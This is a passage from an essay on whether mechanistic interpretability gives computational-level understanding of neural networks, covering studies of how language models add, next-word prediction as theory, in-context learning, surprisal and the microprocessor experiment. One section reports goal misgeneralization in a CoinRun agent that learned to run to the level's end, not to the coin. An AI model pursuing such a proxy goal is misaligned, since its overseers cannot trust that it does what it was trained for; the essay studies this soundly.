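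The last-digit feature is also active in some surprising places. One was a table of astronomical measurements. An observation began at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

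These cases help explain why a system that predicts text should be able to add. Its training data contains sums even where nobody has written a plus sign. In a yearly journal, for example, the volume number and the date increase together. This explanation is a small piece of computational theory based on facts about documents. Lindsey and colleagues say it is still an open problem how the model recognises that such a text calls for addition.

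Their tracing method works on a substitute network with more readable features, which only approximates the model, and it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They ran the citation experiment on the model itself, so it is stronger evidence for the last-digit path than the diagram alone.

### Heuristics or trigonometry?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a less orderly process in four other language models. They concentrated on Llama3-8B, which receives every number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so it would have to recover the digits before adding column by column. They used activation patching to identify about 200 important units in each later layer for each arithmetic operation. They then examined which sums activated each unit and which answers it made more likely.

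Many units followed simple rules. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and favoured answers in that range. For 226 − 68, this rule alone leaves many possible answers. If another unit favoured results ending in 8 and a third favoured results between 140 and 165, only 158 would fit all three rules. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection of rules a "bag of heuristics". A computer program matched 91% of the important units to at least one rule.

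They tested this account by switching off all the units that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The remaining accuracy fits their account, since several rules support each answer. Incorrect answers came from the units giving the correct answer slightly less support on average, not from a shortage of relevant rules. The researchers acknowledge that they defined the types of rule themselves, so the model's own categories could differ.

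*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports an algorithm much closer to Nanda and colleagues' clock. According to the study, language models represent a number as a point on a helix, a curve that winds around as it climbs. The height can record the number's rough size, and the position around the curve can record its place in a repeating cycle, such as the cycle of last digits. Layers 14 to 18 of the main model combine the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum, and later layers read the answer from it. The study concludes that all three models tested use the clock algorithm.

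These accounts overlap. A unit that reads one part of a helix would be active for sums of a certain size or with a certain last digit, so it would look like one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves and say many of the heuristics build on those waves. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also correspond to the height and angle of a helix.

The conflict is about how the model gets from the two numbers to their sum. Nikankin and colleagues deny that the models use a single coherent algorithm, but the clock is one. Claude's last-digit feature is more like an entry in a table, which would need 55 entries to cover every pair of digits. A clock with ten positions needs no table because it adds angles. It adds 216 degrees for the 6 to 324 degrees for the 9 and gets 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus the half turn that stands for 5.

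A helix for the sum isn't enough to show that a model uses the clock, because a table or a bag of heuristics could produce one too. In Zhong and colleagues' networks, the pizza also represents the sum on a circle, but without the clock's multiplication. A better test would be to change the activations for 6 to a point halfway between 6 and 7. A clock should then produce a result halfway between 5 and 6, whereas a table has no entry for 6½ and might return the result for 6 or for 7. Different models may also use different methods, or a single model may combine methods, as some of Zhong and colleagues' small networks did.

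If Nikankin and colleagues are right, a full account of how these models add would be a Type 2 theory in Marr's sense, even though addition has a clean Type 1 theory. Someone who fully understood why addition is the right operation for a cash register would still have to list a few thousand units to explain how Llama3-8B adds.

### Knowing the function in advance

In all of these studies, the researchers knew what the network was supposed to compute before they looked inside, so they could check every answer and look for quantities such as a + b in the activations. Nanda and colleagues could also choose the right mathematical tool, the Fourier transform, which reveals the waves because it suits numbers that wrap around under addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that the Fourier transform is specific to that task.

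Researchers had applied the same transform to networks trained to multiply modulo 113, found every frequency present, and suspected a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the extra frequencies came from using the wrong transform. With the transform that suits multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to convert multiplication into addition.

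A smaller modulus shows how this works. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number except zero is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds their exponents, 2 and 3, and looks up 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The researchers could find this method in the network because mathematicians already knew it. Someone who had only the weights and didn't know the task was multiplication would have had little reason to try that transform.

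Researchers can know the correct output for every input and still disagree about which algorithm a network uses. McCracken and colleagues recount one such dispute, over networks trained to combine permutations, or ways of reordering a list. One group concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Another group studied networks trained under the same conditions and instead found circuits based on sets of related permutations.

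The closest thing to an exception is the citation of *Polymer*, where the circuit helped Lindsey and colleagues discover what the model was computing. They looked at where an addition feature was active and found the model doing a sum they had not known about. But they could interpret the feature only because they had first studied it on ordinary sums, where they already knew the function.

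## Whether the training objective can serve as the computational theory

Nobody can write down everything a language model should compute, the way they can for addition, but its builders know what they trained it to do. Some cognitive scientists think this knowledge provides much of the computational theory before anyone looks inside the network.

### The case for starting with the objective

Ku and colleagues argue that a model's behaviour and mechanisms are hard to understand, but its training objective isn't, because people wrote it. Research at the computational level can start from the objective and reason towards the behaviour and mechanisms. Marr, by contrast, could see that vision works but had to figure out what it computes and why.

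The objective is also precise. If a model gives probability p to the word that comes next, its loss on that word is −log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for a probability of 1/8. The average loss over a large body of text is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word follows the text before it.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) generalize the idea in *Embers of Autoregression*. (Autoregression is another name for next-word prediction.) They compare language models to animals, whose abilities often reflect the problems they had to solve. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds and find them months later. They do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which rely much less on buried seeds. A biologist could predict this from how the birds live, without studying their brains.

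Following the psychologist John Anderson, McCoy and colleagues describe the problem a system solves by its goal, its environment and its computational limits. For a language model, these are next-word prediction, text from the internet, and the limits on what a transformer can compute. This is the strongest version of the proposal because it includes the environment, as Bechtel and Shagrir's reading of Marr requires.

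### Predicting a model's mistakes

McCoy and colleagues used this description to predict which questions a model would get wrong. Their argument starts from Bayes' rule. For a given input, the probability of an output is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well the input fits a possible answer, and the second measures how common that answer is as a piece of text. When a question has only one right answer, the first factor should be zero for every other answer, so it shouldn't matter how common the right one is. But a trained network rarely learns the first factor perfectly. If it leaves that factor above zero for a wrong answer, it can choose that answer because it is more common than the right one.

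For example, suppose a model has to count the letters in a list and has narrowed the answer to 29 or 30. The list favours the right answer by 3 to 1, and the number 30 is five times as common in text as 29. If the right answer is 30, the odds in its favour are 15 to 1. If the right answer is 29, the odds are 3 to 5, so the model will usually get it wrong. A model could behave this way without calculating the two factors separately. McCoy and colleagues say they are describing the problem at Marr's computational level, not the algorithm the model uses.

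In their tests, GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly 97% of the time but 29 letters only 17% of the time. When decoding messages in rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, it got 51% right if the answer was a probable sentence and 13% if it was an improbable string of words. Its accuracy at reversing the order of a list of words also fell, from 97% for probable answers to 53% for improbable ones.

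Networks predictably do better with familiar material. A more specific prediction was that the probability of the output would affect accuracy more than the probability of the input. A rare input lowers accuracy only if the model has had too little practice with it. A rare output can lower accuracy for the same reason, and also because a model that is unsure favors more probable outputs. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13, its accuracy was 21% for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones, a smaller gap than for decoding, where the sentence is the output.

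*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) found a similar pattern in GPT-4o. With a shift of three letters, the most common version of the cipher, the model decoded every message made of English words but only 28% of those made of nonsense words. With a shift of nine, it decoded 68% and 32%, respectively. The same rule solves all four kinds of message, so a model that had learned it should do about equally well on each.

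### Models trained to reason

These results are now old. Newer models often write out a long series of steps before they answer, and their developers train them to do this by rewarding success. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). o1-preview did much better than earlier models overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more reasoning before giving an improbable answer.

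The effect of task rarity had almost disappeared. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words nearly as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% and 100%), though using the second letters took far more reasoning. Scores this high could hide a remaining weakness, so McCoy and colleagues made some of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", the model was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It decoded rot-13 and the much rarer rot-12 about equally well when the message was a probable sentence, but did better on rot-13 when it wasn't. This fits the argument from Bayes' rule that how common a task is matters only when the model is unsure.

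Another test of ciphers fits the theory less well. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) showed models three encrypted messages with their solutions and asked them to decode another. A later version of o1 decoded 79% of messages in Atbash, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, but only 60% of those in rot-13. The theory predicts the opposite if rot-13 is more common in internet text, as seems likely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did do better on rot-13. Atbash may also be easier to recognise from examples because it has only one version, whereas a model that sees a shift cipher such as rot-13 still has to work out the size of the shift.

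Other studies that included reasoning models suggest that familiar wording still helps. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that models solved logic problems best when the variables were single letters, as they probably are in most training examples, and worst when they were random strings of 20 characters. Long strings are also harder to copy, so familiarity may not be the only reason. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight models on probability problems. The models scored 96% on standard exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones, and their performance fell by more than 20% when a well-known problem was disguised.

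In recent studies, the effect of reasoning on counting varied with what the model had to count. On the five letter-counting questions in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models together got 80.3% right without reasoning and 99.3% with a lot of it. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as a row of the letter "a" separated by commas. The median model usually gave the exact count for strings of up to 50 items, and the best model for up to 627. Turning reasoning on made no difference to the median model, perhaps because a note written partway through the count can't be matched to a particular place in the string.

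A model counts almost perfectly up to its limit, so a model with a limit of 300 should have no special trouble with 29. Beyond the limit, many of the answers that are far off are round numbers. McCoy and colleagues' theory would predict this for a model that has lost count, because round numbers are common in text, although people also guess round numbers. But their theory doesn't explain some other errors. When Gemini 3.7 Flash went past its limit, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. The number 217 is probably not much more common in text than 317. These errors look like slips in the counting procedure, which would need an explanation at the algorithmic level.

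### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

The objective may also explain in-context learning, an ability that nobody trained for directly. Induction heads partly explain how language models learn from their prompts, but not why training to predict text produces this ability.

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suggest that it comes from the way documents hang together. In their account, each document has a hidden "concept", such as a topic or a format, that influences all of its words. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far:

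P(next word | prompt) = Σ P(next word | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all possible concepts. Examples in a prompt are evidence about the concept, so a model that has learned to predict ordinary documents will also learn from examples.

Suppose a model was trained on many lists of countries and cities. In 80% of the lists, the city is usually the country's largest, and in the other 20% it is usually the capital. When a country's largest city is not its capital, 90% of entries follow the list's rule and 10% give the other city. With no examples in the prompt, the model should give Ankara a 26% chance of following "Turkey", because most lists would give Istanbul. Now suppose the prompt starts with "Brazil: Brasília, Australia: Canberra". Both cities are capitals, but neither is its country's largest. These two examples raise the chance that this is a list of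 capitals from 20% to 95%, and the chance of Ankara from 26% to 86%.

A prompt made of separate examples doesn't look much like an ordinary document, because it jumps abruptly from one example to the next. Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor can still learn the task from enough examples, provided the concepts are different enough to tell apart. They also trained small networks on artificial text with hidden concepts. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, except when all the training text shared a single concept. The training objective was the same in both cases, so this ability depended on the structure of the data.

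Trained networks don't always make the inference we would expect from this account. Suppose a network has seen only sequences of flips from two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that does so 80% of the time. It then sees a new coin land heads 60 times in 100 flips. If it assumes that every coin is one of the two it knows, it should be almost certain that this is the 80% coin and predict heads with probability 0.8. If it assumes that all biases are equally likely, it should predict heads with probability of about 0.6. Both predictions come from Bayesian inference, but with different priors.

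*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines when networks use each kind of assumption. Networks trained on a few such tasks behaved as though only those tasks existed. Networks trained on many tasks first learned the general solution, and some later switched to the specific tasks they had seen. Wurgaft and colleagues explained this as a tradeoff between accuracy and simplicity, since remembering every task makes predictions slightly better but requires a more complicated solution. With a few constants fitted to the networks' behaviour, their account predicted the networks' outputs throughout training without using the weights. But the account relies on a preference for simplicity, which is not part of the training objective.

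### Predicting the geometry of activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) went further and predicted what researchers would find inside a network. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, they trained small transformers on sequences of symbols generated by processes with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a process can use the symbols so far to work out how likely each hidden state is. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities a belief state.

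One simple process of this kind produces a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin flip, and repeats. Call the three states "zero", "one" and "flip", after what comes next. An observer who starts watching at a random moment should have these beliefs:

| Symbols so far | Zero | One | Flip | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
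| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After two 1s, for example, the observer knows that the second came from the coin flip, because the process always follows its fixed 1 with a flip. The next symbol must therefore be 0.

In the last two rows, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the beliefs differ. Suppose the next symbol is 0 in both cases. After 1, 0, 0, the following symbol must be 1, while after 0, 1, 0, it must be 0. An observer who remembered only the odds for the next symbol could not tell these cases apart.

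When a process has three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. Shai and colleagues predicted that a network's activations would contain a copy of the arrangement of beliefs. In one three-state process, the beliefs form a fractal, a shape with detail at every scale. They found the fractal in the activations of a transformer trained on that process, using only a linear map from the activations to the triangle. In another process, where several beliefs give the same odds for the next symbol, they had to combine activations from several layers to recover the arrangement. That makes sense if the last layer mostly keeps the information needed to predict the next symbol.

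This is probably the best evidence for the proposal. The researchers started from the objective and the structure of the environment, worked out what an ideal predictor should keep track of, and found it in the network. But the argument doesn't explain the whole result. An ideal predictor must distinguish different beliefs, but prediction doesn't require the activations to line up with those beliefs in such a simple way, so that alignment is a discovery about trained transformers.

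It also helped that Shai and colleagues had chosen the process themselves. To make the same prediction for a model trained on human writing, someone would have to specify the hidden states behind that writing.

### A goal is not yet a theory

The most basic objection is that next-word prediction is only a goal, and Marr did not think that "take the opponent's king" was a theory of chess. Suppose we train two identical transformers to predict the next symbol, one on fair coin flips and the other on the process above. The best solution for the coin flips is to always give each symbol a probability of 1/2, which requires no memory. The other network has to track the probabilities of three hidden states. The objective is the same for both, so knowing it doesn't help us tell these solutions apart.

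The natural reply is to include the data and its structure in the theory, as McCoy and colleagues already do. They used the fact that 30 is more common in text than 29 to make their prediction about counting, and Xie and colleagues' account depends on documents having a consistent topic or format. With this addition, the proposal can produce computational theories in Marr's full sense, because facts about documents play the role that facts about surfaces played in his theory of stereo vision.

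However, this reply gives up some of what made the proposal attractive. Ku and colleagues recommended starting with the objective because people wrote it and therefore understand it. People also wrote the text, but no one understands everything that makes it predictable. A model that accurately predicts the next line of a proof or the end of a joke must be using some regularity, but specifying that regularity is much harder than counting how often a number occurs. For most of what language models do, the objective is easier to specify than the rest of the theory.

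### The coin at the end of the level

Even a complete description of the objective and the data would only give us the ideal solution, and a trained network may compute something else. For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1, but Ku and colleagues describe how GPT-4's estimates, much like people's, systematically failed to do so. They suggest using such departures from the ideal to find out what needs explaining at the other levels. This is sensible, but if we credit every success to the computational theory and blame every failure on the algorithm, no result could count against the theory. McCoy and colleagues avoid this problem by predicting which of two questions should be harder. Those predictions could turn out to be wrong, as the results for Atbash suggest.

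A network can also reach the ideal in training and still learn the wrong function. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The agent got a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it and went to the end of the level anyway. It still avoided obstacles well, so its skills had carried over to the new situation, but it had learned to go to the end of the level rather than to the coin.

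Treating the reward as the computational theory of this agent would wrongly imply that it computes a route to the coin, and nothing in the training levels would have revealed the error.

The data does explain how the mistake was possible, because reaching the end and reaching the coin were the same thing in every training level, so both strategies earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became much less common when they moved the coin in even a small percentage of the training levels.

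But the reply is incomplete, because the reward and the data fit both strategies equally well and so can't explain why the agent learned to go to the end of the level instead of finding the coin. "Keep going right" may be easier to learn than recognising a coin, but that is a claim about the network and how it trains, which belongs to McCoy and colleagues' category of computational limits. The preference for simplicity in Wurgaft and colleagues' account plays a similar role. Morwani and colleagues' theorem about modular addition also relies on a penalty on large weights to explain why networks use waves when other solutions are just as accurate.

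A defender of the proposal could include all of this in the theory. The theory would then explain more, but people understand the objective much better than they understand how training arrives at one of several equally good solutions. In practice, the quickest way to find out what the CoinRun agent had learned was to test it with the coin in a different place.

### When the objective changes

After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions, give answers that people rate highly, and solve problems by reasoning. McCoy and colleagues left this further training out of their 2023 analysis, reasoning that next-word prediction takes up much more of the training and so probably shapes the model more. After testing o1, they concluded that a complete analysis has to consider every kind of optimisation that went into a system.

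The results fit this view. The model had become much better at following simple procedures, as one would expect from training in reasoning, but it still did better with probable answers, as one would expect from training on text. However, an account with two objectives can explain almost any mixture of improvement and failure after the fact. To test it properly, researchers would have to predict in advance how much of an effect would survive a given amount of further training.

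It can also be hard to tell which objective causes a behaviour. Avena and colleagues found that a misleading suggestion in the prompt reduced models' performance on probability problems by up to 34%. Next-word prediction could explain this, because what follows a suggestion in ordinary text often agrees with it. So could training on people's ratings, if people prefer answers that agree with them. One could separate these explanations by giving a model the same problems before and after it is trained on ratings.

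Training on ratings also weakens the claim that people know the objective because they wrote it. Developers often can't collect a rating for every answer, so they train a second network to predict the ratings and use its output as the reward. The objective is then partly another network that nobody fully understands. One can still treat the raters and their preferences as part of the environment, like the people who wrote the training text, but a theory of what people like in an answer is no easier to write down than a theory of what makes text predictable.

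### Is surprisal a theory?

Researchers who study reading have a related dispute. According to surprisal theory, the less predictable a word is, the more effort it takes to read. A word's surprisal is −log p, the quantity that a language model's training objective adds up. Researchers now usually calculate surprisal with language models and compare the results with reading times. Many of them regard the theory as an explanation at Marr's computational level because it doesn't depend on how the reader represents a sentence.

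Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues disagree in *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026). They don't object to the original theory, which the linguist John Hale proposed in 2001. Hale calculated the probabilities from an explicit grammar, so his theory could explain why a word was unexpected. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", for example, most readers stumble at "fell" because they have taken "raced" to be the main verb, which leaves no role for "fell". A language model may also give "fell" a very low probability, but we can't tell why from the probability alone.

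Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also compared how three small models work internally. GPT-2 and Pythia predict the next word, while RoBERTa fills in blanks. The probabilities that GPT-2 and Pythia gave to the endings of about 3,000 sentences were highly correlated (0.92). They then read off each layer's ten best guesses for the next word and counted how many were real words. In Pythia, almost none were in the early layers, and the number rose steadily until it levelled off in the later layers. In GPT-2, many were real words from the start, but the number dropped just before the last layer. In RoBERTa, the number fell in the middle layers and then recovered.

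They conclude that surprisal values from different models are not interchangeable. They are probably right to warn against picking whichever model best fits the reading times, but the comparison doesn't show that surprisal fails as a computational-level account. Marr separated the levels because two systems can compute nearly the same function by different algorithms, as GPT-2 and Pythia seem to do.

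In 2025, the maintainers of the Natural Stories Corpus, a widely used set of reading times, announced that the times in the original release were off by one position. Researchers had therefore been comparing each word's surprisal with the reading time of a neighbouring word, yet they had still found that surprisal predicted the times well. Effort can spill over from one word to the next, so this doesn't refute the theory that less predictable words take more effort to read, but it shows that a good fit was weak evidence for it.

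This criticism is aimed at theories of human reading, but it also applies to neural networks in one respect. A theory of a language model has to explain the model's probabilities, so those probabilities can't also be the theory. The reply is the same as for the objective, that the theory has to include whatever in the language makes a word likely or unlikely. Hale's grammar did this for one kind of regularity, and he could write it down because linguists had already worked out much of English syntax.

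## The argument that computational-level understanding is still missing

Nobody has written down anything comparable to Hale's grammar for most of what large language models do, and there is an argument that finding more circuits will not change this:

1. Vision theorists such as Marr wanted to know what a visual system computes and why that computation suits its task.
2. Mechanistic interpretability describes the parts of a network and the operations they perform.
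3. No description of parts and operations shows why the computation suits the task.
4. Nothing else supplies that explanation for large models.
5. So a computational-level understanding of large models is still missing.

He et al. come close to this conclusion. They write that interpretability researchers have mostly asked implementational questions and some algorithmic ones, while the computational level "remains relatively underexplored".

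### Premise 1: what vision theorists wanted

This is true of Marr but less true of his field, since most vision researchers who complained about learned features wanted steps they could inspect or failures they could predict. This objection doesn't defeat the argument, which depends only on "why" being worth asking, whether or not everyone asked it.

The argument depends on Bechtel and Shagrir's reading of Marr, in which the computational level includes the environment. Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, describes the computational level as a statement of which outputs go with which inputs, and adds that cognitive scientists now usually mean the best possible outputs given some assumptions. If stating only the inputs and outputs were enough, it would be false that computational-level understanding is still missing, since anyone can say that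 a model turns French sentences into English ones.

### Premise 2: what interpretability describes

This premise is too generous in one respect. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, say that an explanation of a mechanism should specify its parts, what each part does, and how they work together to produce the behaviour. They criticise a great many studies for only finding parts that affect the behaviour, without specifying what those parts do.

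Vilas and colleagues use the example of factual recall, such as completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Researchers had found that certain middle layers of a language model carry factual information. But Peter Hase and colleagues found that you can't reliably choose which layers to edit by finding where a fact is. Vilas and colleagues suspect that researchers had misjudged what the layers do because nobody had spelled out step by step how the model produces its answer.

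One could also object that the premise is too narrow, because some interpretability research does explain why a computation suits its task. Morwani and colleagues' theorem about modular addition does so in part, as does the discovery that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses addition to predict the year of a journal volume. But the explanation came from mathematics in the first case and from how journals number their volumes in the second, not from the circuit itself. The premise fairly describes what circuit research usually produces, though not everything its researchers do.

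### Premise 3: the microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much people can learn from a system's parts, using a system whose design people already understand. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. A simulation based on that work gives the state of every transistor at every moment.

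In place of an animal's behaviour, Jonas and Kording used the first few seconds of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They tried several methods:

- **Damage.** They forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Damaging any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 transistors stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. The rest made no difference.
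- **Tuning.** They measured how often each transistor switched on at different levels of brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but the five examples they present are not directly involved in setting it.
- **Rhythms.** They averaged the activity in small regions of the chip and found oscillations much like those in brain recordings. On a chip, these are by-products of the computation.
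- **Influence.** They tested whether the past activity of one region helped to predict another's. This correctly showed that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
- **Shared patterns.** They summarised the activity of all the transistors with six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but finding them reveals little about how the chip processes information.

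The damage experiment shows how easily such results mislead. The transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that are not specific to any game. But suppose that starting Donkey Kong involves adding two large numbers and starting the other games does not. A broken transistor in the circuit that carries into the highest digit would then stop only Donkey Kong, and a neuroscientist might mistakenly report a "Donkey Kong transistor".

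Jonas and Kording concluded that their results fell well short of what an electrical engineering student knows about the chip. They had perfect data, so the problem was not a lack of measurements.

This supports the premise less directly than it might seem to. Jonas and Kording asked how circuit elements give rise to computation, which is mostly an algorithmic question. They showed that popular methods can fail to find the algorithm, but they didn't show that a correct account of the algorithm would leave something out. They also blamed the methods rather than a limit on human understanding. But one of their suggested remedies is close to Marr's view. If they had known that the chip contains adders, they could have searched for them.

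The better reason to accept the premise is that a computation's usefulness depends on things outside the circuit. Suppose Jonas and Kording had found the adder and described it perfectly. They would know that it adds, but not whether a given sum moves a character across the screen or updates the score, because that depends on the program. They also would not know why a game needs to do either. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow remarked in 1961 that a wing would be "a most mystifying structure" to someone who did not know that birds fly.

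#### Do trained networks allow better experiments?

Access can't be the main difference between studying a trained network and studying Jonas and Kording's simulated chip, because researchers can observe and change everything in both.

Controlling the task more tightly may make a system easier to understand. Jonas and Kording ran only the start of three complicated programs on a simulated chip, and they thought damaging transistors would have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Interpretability researchers can get close to this by comparing two prompts that differ in one word, or by training a small network only to add.

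Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, gives another reason to expect better results. Neuroscientists designed their methods for systems in which many units each add up weighted signals from others, and trained networks resemble the brain in this respect more than a chip does. Lindsay proposes judging a method by whether it leads to a hypothesis that later experiments confirm. Not knowing in advance how the network works even helps with this approach, because people who already know the answer may credit a method with finding it when their own knowledge guided them there. The same worry applies to the studies of addition.

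This is a good reply to pessimism about finding algorithms. Lindsay says that the kind of understanding neuroscientists usually seek roughly matches Marr's algorithmic level, so success would give us better descriptions of operations but wouldn't explain why those operations suit the task.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers can measure, repeat and manipulate a language model's training as well as its internal operations. They can retrain a small network on different data, whereas they can't raise a person again in a world without corners. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in some of the CoinRun training levels, and their results helped explain why the agent had learned to run to the right. Such experiments go beyond describing parts because they show how changing the environment affects what a network learns. They don't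 refute the premise, but they suggest how researchers could find out what they can't learn from the parts.

#### Doesn't a label already refer to the world?

When researchers label a feature "French text" or "fur", they are already describing something outside the network. Vilas and colleagues note that cognitive neuroscientists often define a representation as a state that carries information about external objects or events relevant to the ability they want to explain. On this definition, a description of what a network's parts represent must refer to objects or events outside the network.

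This objection has some force, because a feature's label often makes it easy to work out why a model would need that feature. For example, documents in French usually continue in French, so a model that has to predict the next word should keep track of the language.

But the label doesn't contain this explanation, and a similar one is much harder to give for other features. "Curve with lines sticking out at right angles" accurately describes what most excites InceptionV1's curve detectors, but Cammarata and colleagues couldn't tell whether the preference was useful. A label can also be wrong about a part's role even when the correlation behind it is strong, as with the transistors that seemed tuned to brightness.

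The premise is therefore true, but the amount left unexplained varies. For many features, a sentence of common knowledge would fill the gap. The gap is largest where people don't know which regularities in the world the network is using.

### Premise 4: whether anything else fills the gap

The training objective is the obvious candidate for a computational-level explanation. Together with facts about the training text, it explains a good deal, but not why training settles on one of several equally good solutions. He and colleagues draw an analogy with evolution. Even if the brain's only objective were to help produce offspring, biologists would still have to explain vision and memory separately.

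Behavioural experiments are another candidate, because they can show what information a network relies on without anyone having to identify a circuit. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which an object's shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Convolutional networks trained to recognise objects relied more on texture, whereas people rely more on shape. Later research suggested that this tendency came from the training data rather than the networks' design. Presumably, shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs, so a network can name most objects from texture alone.

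He and his colleagues use this example to show that the levels can be hard to separate. One researcher might say that people and networks both compute the names of objects but use different algorithms. Another might say that the networks instead compute which object has a given texture. Both descriptions are reasonable, but the second is more useful for predicting what the networks will do with the elephant-skinned cat.

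These results show that "nothing else" is too strong. Behavioural experiments and facts about the training data and the objective explain some of what networks compute and why. But they have explained particular tendencies, such as the preference for texture or for the number 30, and not abilities like writing a proof or following an argument. Computational-level understanding of large models is therefore patchy and mostly missing.

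### Perhaps there is no short theory to find

Kording later took a more radical position in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019), which argues that a trained network may have no description short enough for people to understand. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but its knowledge after training is spread over millions of weights.

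Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody knows of a similarly short set of rules for Go. Even if we count only reasonable games, with perhaps 800 moves and 100 options for each, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰, and a rule that excluded half would leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. They also think the useful rules have a long tail, so however many of the best ones a player has learned, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to play better.

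Recognising objects also requires a lot of arbitrary knowledge. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children and clowns, and are red in a famous song. No one could derive all this from a principle. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend explaining the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, which fit on a few pages, and merely pointing to the data.

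Some scientists hope for a description in between, like the temperature and pressure of a gas, which allow accurate predictions without describing every atom. Lillicrap and Kording reply that this works for a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. Each cell in a brain may be different, and its state may reflect everything the animal has learned.

Much of this argument is about descriptions detailed enough to build a working system, but a computational theory doesn't need that much detail. A telephone directory is hard to shorten, but a few sentences can explain why people look up names in it and why alphabetical order helps. Likewise, Marr's rules for stereo vision don't list the surfaces in the world, and a theory of factual recall could leave out the individual facts.

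Go is a harder case because what makes one position better than another may just be the long list of considerations. A theory that left them out might contain little more than the advice to surround territory. If so, the best available explanation would be what Marr called a Type 2 theory. Lillicrap and Kording therefore give a good reason to doubt that every ability has a short theory, but no reason to conclude that none does.

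Lillicrap and Kording also admit that researchers may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. To pass their test, the language would have to let people write a powerful network directly, without training. Cammarata and colleagues met a very small version of this test when they wrote curve detectors by hand. Lindsay is more optimistic, and thinks it reasonable to expect at least some description shorter than a list of every weight and activation. Failing to find one after extensive analysis would itself be an important discovery.

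### Starting from the data or from the algorithm

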